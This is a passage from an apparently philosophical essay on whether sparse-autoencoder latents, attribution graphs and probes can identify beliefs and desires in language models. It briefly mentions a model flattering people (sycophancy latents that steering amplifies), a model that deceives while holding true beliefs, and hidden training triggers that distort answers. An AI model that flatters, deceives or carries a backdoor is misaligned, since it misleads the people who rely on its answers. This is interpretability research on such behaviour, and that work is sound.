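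A high $\alpha$ means features quickly become rare as we go down the list, and a low $\beta$ means extra tiles keep helping even after many have been added. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, which are among the researchers' rough estimates, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single common curved feature took so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

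Such a dictionary could mislead someone looking for beliefs. It might have thousands of latents for one quantity, none of which is a separate judgment, and no latent for a museum's closing day.

But the tiling depended on all the vectors having the same length. When Michaud and colleagues varied the lengths, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably due to the limits of a simple encoder, which also keep ordinary SAEs from splitting without end. The weekday vectors do vary in length, so the worst case may be uncommon in practice, though Michaud and colleagues leave this open.

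An SAE could cover a circle with tiles, or it could use a few latents that are active together and work like horizontal and vertical coordinates, in which case no latent would stand for a day. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping latents, more than the shapes required. Some tiles were also discontinuous. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

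They also suggest a reason why two SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents. Each run may cover the same shape with a different but equally good set, as happened with the plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' toy example.

### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed study of a curve in a language model, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In such text, a new line starts whenever the next word would not fit. The model therefore needs a count of the characters in the current line, but its input is tokens with no character counts. In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

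The researchers used a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. Ten of the latents tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two latents were active for most character counts.

They then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents alone closely reconstructed this curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the average for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Making this replacement in only those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

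Gurnee and colleagues describe the rest of the computation in two ways. The first is in terms of latents. A latent for "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" and another for "this line has 35 to 50 so far" help to activate latents for a nearly full line. Those latents, together with latents for the next word, activate others that predict a line break. Each step is easy to recognise, but a full account has to list the interactions between many pairs of ranges.

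In terms of curves, the model has one curve for the current count and another for the line width. An attention head, which is a component that compares the current token with earlier ones, rotates the first curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Circles show why this works. If the angles $s$ and $t$ stand for the count and the width, the inner product of their vectors is

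$$\cos s\cos t+\sin s\sin t=\cos(s-t),$$

which is largest when the two are equal. Rotating the first vector by a small angle $\varepsilon$ gives $\cos(s+\varepsilon-t)$, which is largest when the count is slightly below the width. One rotation therefore works for every line width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, their product would simply grow with both and have no peak where they match. The model uses several such heads with different offsets, because one head alone would give similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17.

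The researchers needed the latents to find this mechanism. They first tried probes and made little progress because they were testing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly. The mechanism is simple to describe with curves, and Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of describing it with latents a "complexity tax". But a curve is hard to find without knowing which quantity to look for, and the researchers had only the latents for the steps that involve word meanings.

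Dictionaries of different sizes divided this curve into nearly the same ranges, which also complicates the idea that larger dictionaries use smaller tiles. The researchers call the ranges "in some sense canonical" and suspect that they develop from a fixed point at the start of the line. Some latents did split, but according to line width. Three were active at about 20 to 45 characters: one in lines of any width, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly near the end of a line. The similarity of the ranges is good evidence that a set of latents can be stable across dictionary sizes. It doesn't show that the model uses each range as a separate unit, since the rotation acts on the whole curve at once.

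### Does the point halfway mean anything?

If every direction on a curve is a feature, a model has infinitely many features. Grindrod (2026) considers this problem in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, which defends holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. He argues that features are not the basic parts of word meanings, and he wants to place them in the same network of relations as words. That network requires separate nodes, but between any two directions on a curve there is always another.

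Grindrod replies that the point halfway between two meaningful directions need not mean anything. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall have similar directions, but we wouldn't expect to find another meaning between them. The same is true of another model's latents for salt and air conditioning.

This argument is convincing for people and for salt, but it fails for the character count. The latents for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters are neighbours on the curve, and the positions between their centres represent the counts in between. The interventions confirm that these positions affect line breaks. Grindrod allows in a footnote that some meanings, such as that of "tall", look continuous, and the counting study shows that a model can compute with continuous quantities.

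In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long series of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution, and its activation vectors formed a curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700. Sarfati and colleagues could estimate a probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for 300 and 400 without further training. They wouldn't expect this to work for unordered categories such as cats and dogs.

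They then tried to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500 by pushing the vectors in a straight line towards those for 700. The predictions centred on 500 but were spread much too widely. Following the curve kept the spread closer to the correct width. So the point halfway along the straight line still represented an estimate, but a less certain one than the point halfway along the curve.

A continuous curve does not give the model infinitely many distinguishable meanings. Probes for the character count had a typical error of about five characters, so nearby positions on the curve are hard to tell apart. A network with a finite number of nodes might still capture everything that matters, as Grindrod hopes. But the curve has no gaps between meanings, so noise would limit the number of nodes, and someone would have to choose where on the curve to put them.

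### A position as the occupant

Suppose that Claude's estimate that a line has 50 characters so far plays some causal role. The best candidate for the state that plays this role is the activation vector's position on the curve, and no single latent is that position. The latent for 35 to 55 characters is also active at 40, and the one for 45 to 65 is also active at 60, so you need their relative strengths to get 50. A dictionary whose latents cover different ranges would describe the same position, so here the choice of dictionary need not change which state is the best candidate.

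Lewis's functionalism can accept a position on a continuous shape as the occupant of a belief's role, because being at that position is a state with causes and effects. The shape also suits his preference for a single state of belief over a separate one for each proposition, since one curve can provide a family of related judgments.

A shape can also represent confidence. Sarfati and colleagues use "belief" to mean a probability distribution based on the evidence so far. They found that activation vectors varied along one curve as the mean of the distribution changed and along another as its spread changed. When the mean of the numbers in the prompt jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean soon followed, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to its correct value. This change of belief was a movement through the space of activation vectors, and we would miss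 it if we only watched for one latent to switch off and another to switch on.

Part of the problem of detail remains, because we still have to decide how close to 50 a position must be to count as the judgment that there are 50 characters. If the positions for 49 and 51 have the same effects on the model's predictions, their causal role gives us no reason to treat them as different judgments.

We also don't know how many beliefs this account covers. The clearest shapes in language models each concern one kind of quantity, such as days, ages or colours, whereas some philosophers compare a person's whole system of beliefs to a map. Engels and colleagues found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method misses them. The belief that the museum closes on Mondays involves a day, which the model may well store as an angle, but nobody has shown that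 the model stores the link between the museum and that day as a position on any shape.

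## Does the model's own processing favour one level of detail?

The case of 49 and 51 characters suggests a general answer to the problem of dictionary size. A dictionary describes what an activation vector contains, but whether a state plays the role of a belief depends on its causes and effects, so the right level of detail is the one at which later layers use the information. If later layers respond to a building being closed and never to the type of building, the broad state is the better candidate for the belief, even if a large dictionary has many separate latents for closed museums and closed shops. The right level would then depend on the model, not on the researcher's choice of dictionary.

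Some philosophers who write about language models already require something similar. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a recent proposal that a state represents something only if it helps to cause the relevant behaviour and the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success. Their example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers held this latent at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge. The latent can therefore affect what the model writes, but the experiment tested only one latent from one dictionary, so we can't tell from it whether a broader latent for bridges, or several narrower ones, would have been a better unit.

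### From Dallas to Austin

The reply can be applied to a short computation that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied closely in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. The prompt never mentions Texas, so if the model takes the same route, it must represent Texas internally along the way. That representation would be a candidate for the active judgment that the state containing Dallas is Texas.

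To look for it, they built an attribution graph, a diagram of how latents influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method:

1. Replace the neurons with latents. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process each token separately. A cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, learns to reproduce the output of the neurons from a few active latents. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, about 235 of them active on each token.
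2. Hold the rest fixed. The researchers add the transcoder's errors back as constants and keep the attention patterns that the model had on this prompt. The altered model then gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. Measure the links. The input to each latent is now a simple sum, to which latent $s$ contributes its activity times the weight of its connection to latent $t$, or $a_s w_{s\to t}$. If a Texas latent has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.2 to a latent that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 0.6.
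4. Remove the unimportant latents. The researchers take the sizes of all the links, rescale them so that the links into each latent add up to 1, and put them in a matrix $N$. The influence of every latent on every other, along paths of any length, is then

$$N+N^2+N^3+\dots=(I-N)^{-1}-I,$$

where $N^2$ covers two-step paths, such as from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Keeping the latents that account for about 80% of the influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of them.

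Hundreds of latents can still remain, so the researchers sort related ones by hand into groups called supernodes. In the Dallas graph, the group for Dallas activates a group for Texas, and the group for the word "capital" activates a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas group and the naming group together activate a group that promotes "Austin".

The graph describes the altered model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the groups in the original model. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their usual activity. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

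They then changed only the middle step. They identified a group of latents for California using a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but needed a stronger intervention. This is good evidence that later layers use information about the state to choose the capital. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing Texas with California would probably not have produced "Sacramento".

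### How much the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues also found direct links from the Dallas latents to "Austin", so the two-step route is only part of the computation. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, it can't explain why the model moves information from one token to another. The transcoder's errors enter the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes.

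*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) examines nearly the same prompt in Gemma 2 2B. In a hand-made diagram for that model, 21 latents sorted into five groups carry only 30% of the prompt's influence on the answer. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method sorts 458 latents into eight groups, which carry 53%.

A transcoder can also distort the steps it does show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model whose mechanism is known. It shows that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a computation with several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same results, and that the usual sparsity penalties can encourage this. In real language models, different types of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour. The evidence in the Dallas case is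 stronger than in most, because the graph kept the middle step and the swap confirmed it in the original model. Still, the number of steps in a graph depends on the transcoder as well as on the model.

### Did the researchers find the groups or choose them?

Ameisen and colleagues call their grouping of latents "inherently somewhat subjective". They group latents either because they are active on similar texts or because they have similar effects, depending on what they want to explain. In one of their prompts, the model has to complete an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers group them together because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Similarly, one latent in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. The legal part is irrelevant to naming the capital, but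 it could matter a great deal on another prompt.

However, Lindsey and colleagues settled their groups before they measured the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. Other researchers have found the middle step with quite different methods. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort latents using only written descriptions of them. For 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, it produced a group for the unmentioned state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening it made the answer more likely.

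Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, used no dictionary. They grouped the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by the prompt words that drive them and the answers they promote. Silencing a group their system labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Silencing most other groups had little effect. So the Texas step is probably part of how the models compute the answer, and not just a product of how one team draws its diagrams.

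The boundaries of the groups are less certain. Lindsey and colleagues have separate groups for Dallas and Texas, whereas Arora and colleagues, who set the total number of groups to 64 by hand, have one group whose label covers both. In Patel and colleagues' method, the level of detail depends on the prompt, so on the Dallas prompt several neighbouring southern states might share a group while Texas keeps its own.

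Patel and colleagues also show that a coherent group can still be at the wrong level of detail. When they applied their method to addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups had a name that referred to a step of arithmetic. Most of the others stood for particular digits or for numbers in general. Yet a language model given a group's description could pick the group's member out of ten latents 87% of the time. A group's making sense to a reader is therefore weak evidence that the model under study computes with it.

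Birardi and Paulo compared the two groupings by using them to change the model's answers. They took prompts about the other 49 states and tried to redirect each answer to Austin by strengthening latents from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the handmade ones. It never worked with random latents, and it worked for only six states with the most influential latents regardless of meaning. The latents to suppress came from the automatic method for both groupings, so the comparison concerns only the latents for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The test clearly separates good groupings from bad ones, but it gives little reason to prefer either of the two good ones, even though one has more than twenty times as many latents as the other.

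### One latent or the whole group

A defender of the causal reply can at least argue that later processing favours groups of latents over single ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Each latent for saying "during" was active on only some, and these latents became less general as the dictionary grew. If producing that word is a role, different latents fill it on different prompts.

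Removing one latent often has little effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, tested SAE latents already known to be tied to particular behaviours. In a preliminary check, it found that removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour. It attributes such failures partly to splitting, since other latents can carry the same information. But where absorption has left one word to a specific latent, removing that latent alone can change the model's answer.

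The same study recommends pushing activation vectors along a latent's direction instead, because this can reveal an effect even when other latents also contribute to it. This is a sensible way to find out what a latent does, but a poor way to choose between levels of detail, because latents from the same split have similar directions and pushing along one also pushes along the others. In the earlier example of dogs and labradors, a push of length 1 along the compound latent moves the vector 0.71 along the dog direction. If the model then writes about dogs, the experiment doesn't show whether it was responding to the labrador or to the dog.

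A push can also succeed with a latent that plays no part in the model's ordinary processing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent's direction can match a true feature even if its encoder never activates when that feature is present. Pushing along that direction could produce all the right effects, but the latent still wouldn't fill the belief role, which requires the right causes as well. A convincing test therefore has to check when the latent is active and what happens without it, as well as the effects of a push.

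Larger groups of latents don't always work better. Birardi and Paulo tried all 2,450 swaps between pairs of states, using the latents for the city, the state and the capital in every combination. About 73% of the swaps succeeded, and in most of those that did, a smaller combination worked better than all three. None of these experiments compares a group of narrow Texas latents with a single broad Texas latent from a smaller dictionary, as a test of feature splitting would need to do.

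### Red, scarlet and proportionality

In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a principle for comparisons of this kind. A cause should be proportional to its effect, which means that it includes everything the effect needed and leaves out whatever made no difference. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle is both scarlet and red, but the pigeon would have pecked at crimson just as readily, so Yablo concludes that the redness is the better candidate for the cause.

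Suppose that $B$ is a broad state and $F$ is one specific way of being in it, as scarlet is one way of being red. To compare them as causes of an effect $E$, we ask what would have happened if $B$ had occurred without $F$:

- If $E$ would still have happened, $B$ was enough, and $F$ adds irrelevant detail.
- If $E$ would not have happened, $B$ was not enough, and $F$ is the better candidate.

The principle doesn't always favour the broader state. Being coloured is even broader than being red, but it isn't enough to make the pigeon peck, since the pigeon ignores green triangles. For a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet, the proportional cause would be the scarlet.

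In the Dallas case, let $B$ be the model representing the state as Texas in any way, and let $F$ be the model doing so with the latent for Texas law active. If the model would still answer "Austin" without that latent, as the results for single latents suggest, then $B$ is the proportional cause of the answer. If the model were instead completing a sentence about a bill before the Texas legislature, it might well choose a different word without the law latent, and then $F$ would be the proportional cause of the word it chose.

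The proportional level of detail can differ even between two effects of the same activation vector. In the base64 example, the letter and digit latents both promoted the prediction of more base64, so the broad state of being in a base64 string is roughly proportional to that effect. But the probability of another digit depends on which of the two latents is active, so the finer state is proportional to the prediction of a digit.

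Addition gives a clearer case, because Ameisen and colleagues intervened on it. To compute 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some latents for the last digits and others for the approximate size of the numbers. Inhibiting the latents for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The last digit was wrong, but the tens digit was still right. So the last digit of the answer depends on the first number's ending in 6, and the tens digit depends largely on its approximate size. Representing the number as exactly 36 is more specific than either effect requires. (The details are less tidy than this suggests, since inhibiting the latents for the 9 in 59 gave 91, which has no obvious explanation.)

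Proportionality therefore fixes a level of detail for each effect, but not one level for the whole model. We can also use it only to compare candidates we already have. If the model would also answer "Austin" when the user told it to, then the state of "either representing the state as Texas or having an instruction to answer Austin" would be enough for the answer, and broader than representing Texas. Nobody would call this state the belief, but to exclude it we need a prior view about which states are natural candidates. For a language model, that view would have to come from a dictionary or some other way of dividing up the model's activity.

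One could also object that the triangle's being scarlet did cause the pecking, in an ordinary sense, and that redness only gives the more useful explanation. Proportionality would then only be a reason to prefer one description of the cause, and both states would still be causes. This would weaken the claim that the model's processing by itself determines which of them is the occupant.

### Letting the belief role choose the effects

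The belief role specifies which effects matter, which gives the defender a good answer to the problem that different effects favour different levels of detail. For example, the role of the belief that the museum closes on Mondays includes the travel plan and the answer "no". Suppose the model has a broad state for the Monday closing and a finer one that also specifies that the closing is for cleaning. The plan and the answer would be the same without the detail about cleaning, so the broad state is proportional to both.

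If someone asks why the museum closes, the model needs the finer state to answer correctly. But giving the reason is part of the role of the belief that the museum closes on Mondays for cleaning, not of the belief that it closes on Mondays. The model can have both beliefs at once, just as the triangle is both red and scarlet. On this view, it is no problem that a model uses information at several levels of detail, because Lewis's method allows different beliefs to have occupants at different levels.

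I find nothing wrong with this answer in principle.

But the Dallas swap tested only one of the many effects in a belief's role, naming a capital. A model that judges Dallas to be in Texas should also answer "Texas" when asked which state Dallas is in, and expect Texas law to apply there. The defender needs the same group of latents, with the same boundaries, to control all of these effects.

Attribution graphs make this hard to check because each one covers a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues note that different members of a category may be active on different prompts, as with the latents for "during". Lindsey and colleagues add that two latents may contribute to the same mechanism because of splitting, so their graphs can make a mechanism look less general than it is. A broad Texas state might therefore pass all the tests even though no fixed list of latents does. Several groups of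 latents might also pass equally well. The groupings of 21 and 458 latents performed almost equally well on the one test they shared.

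## Are dictionary features the right kind of thing to be beliefs or desires?

Even if one group of Texas latents passed every causal test, it would be odd to call that group a belief, because what people believe are claims about Texas, such as that Dallas is in Texas or that Texas is hot. A latent for Texas is at best part of such a belief, and it is also part of the belief that Dallas is not in Texas and of the wish to move to Texas.

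### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes, which are easy to confuse. A concept, such as Texas or cat, usually stands for a thing or a kind of thing. A proposition, such as that Dallas is in Texas, can be true or false, and on one standard view it is made up of concepts. An attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or merely supposing it.

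The difference between concepts and propositions matters in practice. If a system's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

Many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet seem to represent concepts, such as Rwanda, neuroscience and sadness. Chalmers allows that some might represent more than concepts. A latent for unsafe code might represent the proposition that a piece of code is unsafe, and another might represent the model's own uncertainty, which is closer to an attitude. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that latents for security vulnerabilities can respond to abstract discussions of the subject as well as to flawed code. An abstract discussion contains no particular code to judge, so such a latent is probably closer to the concept of a vulnerability than to a proposition about a piece of code.

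Chalmers thinks there cannot be a separate latent for every proposition. For just 6,000 people, there are about 36 million propositions of the form "x admires y", more than the number of latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. A model can also make sense of a sentence that nobody has written before, and a dictionary could hardly have learned a latent for it from existing text.

Chalmers proposes thought logging, or recording an AI system's attitudes as they change, as a long-term goal for interpretability. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, then a judgment, held with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Each entry needs an attitude, a degree, a time and a proposition.

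Running an SAE alongside a model would produce a log of the active latents at each token. The log would show many of the concepts and when they were active, but not how they combine or what attitude the model takes. A latent's activation strength can't serve as a degree of belief either. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is weakly active on texts about similar bridges and other monuments, which reflects how closely the text matches the concept, not the model's confidence in anything.

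### Judgments in the activations, beliefs in the weights

A complete log might also have to be infinite, because someone who believes *P* arguably also believes "*P* or *Q*" for every *Q*. One of Chalmers's solutions is to log only the attitudes active at the time. This suits SAEs, but it leaves out the standing beliefs in a model's weights. For example, while the model is processing a cake recipe, the log would omit its belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

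In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues tried to change a standing belief of this kind in the language model GPT-J. They first corrupted the activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back, and found that a middle layer was particularly important. When they changed the weights there, the model answered "Rome" instead. It also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if its belief had changed.

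However, the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would easily make this inference, so the altered weights filled only part of the belief's role.

### How a model joins concepts

The texts "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." and "Alice lives in Peru. Bob lives in Laos." describe different situations using the same concepts. A list of active latents for Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru would be the same for both. Something else in the model has to connect each person with a country, and researchers call this connection binding.

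*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that a model gives matching tags to the things that belong together. The activation vector for each word then has two parts, one for the concept and one for the tag:

$$Z_{\text{Alice}}=f_E(\text{Alice})+b_E(0),\qquad Z_{\text{Laos}}=f_A(\text{Laos})+b_A(0).$$

Here $f_E$ and $f_A$ give the concept parts for people and countries, and $b_E$ and $b_A$ give the tags. Bob and Peru have tag 1 instead of 0. The model answers where Alice lives by selecting the country whose tag matches hers. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two countries' activation vectors, the model still matched each country with the right person, so the matching did not rely on word order.

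Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these tags to read whole propositions from a model with 13 billion parameters. Their method has three steps:

1. Use simple probes to find every name, country, occupation and food that the activation vectors represent.
2. For each country, occupation or food, measure how well its tag matches the tag of each name.
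3. Join it to the name with the best match, which gives a proposition such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

The second step requires knowing which directions the model uses for tags. Feng and colleagues first moved two people's tags to the midpoint between them, and did the same with their two countries' tags, so that the model could only guess who lived where, with a 50% chance of being right. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one to a person's vector and one to a country's, that together made the correct answer more likely again. To confirm that the directions they found control binding, they swapped two people's tags, which switched what the model matched each person with. This also worked in texts about three people, although they had found the directions using texts about two.

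The probes were trained on sentences in a fixed template but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, where they were nearly as accurate as the model's own answers. They were more accurate than those answers when a misleading instruction in the prompt, a hidden trigger from training or a gender stereotype distorted them. This is good evidence of a state that resembles belief, because people can also believe one thing while saying the opposite. But the probes detect what a text describes, and a model might represent that Alice lives in Laos because it is processing a novel. The probes also cover only a few kinds of fact, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend this approach to goals.

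### Is the occupant a combination of latents?

If Feng and colleagues are right, the best candidate for the judgment that Alice lives in Laos is a pattern across two activation vectors, one representing Alice and the other Laos, with matching tags. An ordinary SAE describes one vector at a time, so it can capture the parts of this pattern but not the match between them. Swapping the tags changes the judgment but not the concepts, so a set of concept latents can't fill the judgment's causal role unless the latents also stand in a certain relation. Lewis's functionalism allows this, since complex states can have causes and effects too.

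The same judgment may depend on different mechanisms in different cases. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models on ten binding tasks and found that models can retrieve a fact by its position in the text, but that this becomes unreliable for facts in the middle. Models combine positional retrieval with two other mechanisms that give sharper signals. The judgment that Alice lives in Laos might therefore depend on a different mixture of mechanisms when that fact appears in the middle of a long list.

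A model also may not gather related judgments in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes to test whether Llama 3.1 70B tracks the contents of several boxes as a text describes changes to them. The activation vectors for the final token did not encode the state of all the boxes. Someone looking for the model's overall view of the boxes in that token's latents would not find it, even if the model could work out the contents of any one box when asked.

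Sometimes, though, a whole proposition does fit in one vector. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied how models represent sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." In their account, a vector pairs each word with its role in the sentence:

$$h=f_{\text{actor}}\otimes r_{\text{subject}}+f_{\text{see}}\otimes r_{\text{verb}}+f_{\text{chef}}\otimes r_{\text{object}}.$$

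The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers. (A further linear step turns the grid into the model's actual activation vector.) Leave out the verb, and let both "actor" and "subject" be $(1,0)$ and both "chef" and "object" be $(0,1)$. The two possible sentences are then

$$\text{actor sees chef}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{chef sees actor}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

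The first column of each grid gives the subject and the second gives the object. If the model only added the two words together, it would get $(1,1)$ for both sentences and lose the difference between them.

Zhang and McCoy used this account to construct SAEs with one latent for each pair of a word and a role, such as "actor as subject". Their sentences used 77 occupations and five verbs, which makes 159 pairs, whereas one latent per sentence would mean almost 30,000 latents. The constructed SAEs explained 92% to 99% of the variance in the sentence vectors of six models. Each latent represents more than a concept but less than a proposition, and the three active latents together determine a sentence's meaning.

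In this case, a plain set of latents could be the occupant. But the sentences all have the same simple form, and the researchers chose the words and roles in advance. In "the judge thinks that the actor saw the chef", two words are subjects, so a latent for "actor as subject" would not show which verb the actor goes with. Zhang and McCoy also think natural language would need far too many word-role pairs if each were a separate, unstructured concept. In their account, "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a part, but an ordinary dictionary lists them as two unrelated items.

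This account also suggests a kind of splitting that would matter more for beliefs than the earlier examples. A small dictionary might have one latent for actors, while a larger one has separate latents for actors as subjects and actors as objects. Only the larger dictionary could then distinguish the judgment that the actor will see the chef from the judgment that the chef will see the actor.

### Four standards for a belief

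None of this explains what makes a proposition something the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for an internal mark that differs between sentences the model takes to be true and those it takes to be false, and that the model uses in deciding what to write. They propose four standards that such a mark can meet to varying degrees.

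Suppose that a small dictionary has one latent for truth in general, and a larger one has separate latents for truths about cities, numbers and so on. This hypothetical split is plausible. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

The first standard is that the mark should be accurate about things the model can be expected to know. The latent for cities might be more accurate about cities than the general one, but it would be inactive on every truth about numbers. Absorption could also make the general latent look inaccurate, because it might be inactive on truths about Paris that a Paris latent had taken over. Accuracy on a particular set of sentences can also be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common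 facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

Coherence requires a model's internal mark of truth to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If "Paris is in France" is marked as true, its negation should be marked as false. The mark should also work for conjunctions, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A general truth latent could do this, but a latent for truths about geography and another for truths about literature would each cover only half of the sentence.

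Uniformity means that the same mark of belief works across subjects. The general latent easily meets this standard, and each narrow one fails it. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt uniformity partly because a uniform mark would let researchers read beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers. They expect what counts as uniform to change as methods such as SAEs improve. The narrow latents might qualify as a collection if there were a rule for which one to check on each subject. The belief role doesn't require beliefs to be convenient to measure, so uniformity is a good reason to work with the general latent but only weak evidence that it fills that role.

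The last standard, use, is the closest to functionalism. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief. Both general and narrow latents could pass such a test. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn that it is hard to know what behavior to expect in general, because true beliefs are as useful to a model that deceives people as to one that informs them.

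The general latent does better on coherence and uniformity, while a narrow one may be more accurate within its own subject, and there is no agreed way to weigh these standards against each other. Neither latent would be the belief that Paris is in France, because a latent for truth is active on many other truths. Whatever plays the role of that belief would have to combine the marker of truth with a representation of the proposition.

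### What would a desire look like?

Desires raise the same problem of combination, but they have a different role. Chalmers describes a common principle that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. He thinks even a thermostat has, in a weak sense, the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, though it may have no mind.

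The latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that look most like desires are those for sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them too readily. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent for sycophantic praise in the smallest dictionary, and latents for sarcastic praise and for a "yeah, me too" kind of empathy in the largest. When researchers held the sycophantic praise latent at five times its normal level, the model's praise became exaggerated, according to United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*.

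The latent may indicate a character trait rather than a desire to please. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The model might have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the results don't show whether it does.

Unlike a habit, a desire leads to different behavior depending on what the system believes. Suppose a user tells the model she hates praise and wants harsh criticism. Strengthening the latent should make the model more critical if the latent is a desire to please her, but should produce more praise if it is a habit of praising people. If a user has expressed no preference, we would expect exaggerated praise in either case.

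What activates a latent also matters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that knowing about lies is different from lying. Similarly, a latent could be active when a model reads a flattering letter, even if the model doesn't want to flatter anyone. Dictionary size adds another difficulty, because a latent in a small dictionary might cover both sincere and sarcastic praise. Such a latent would be a poor candidate for a desire to please, since sarcastic praise usually has the opposite aim.

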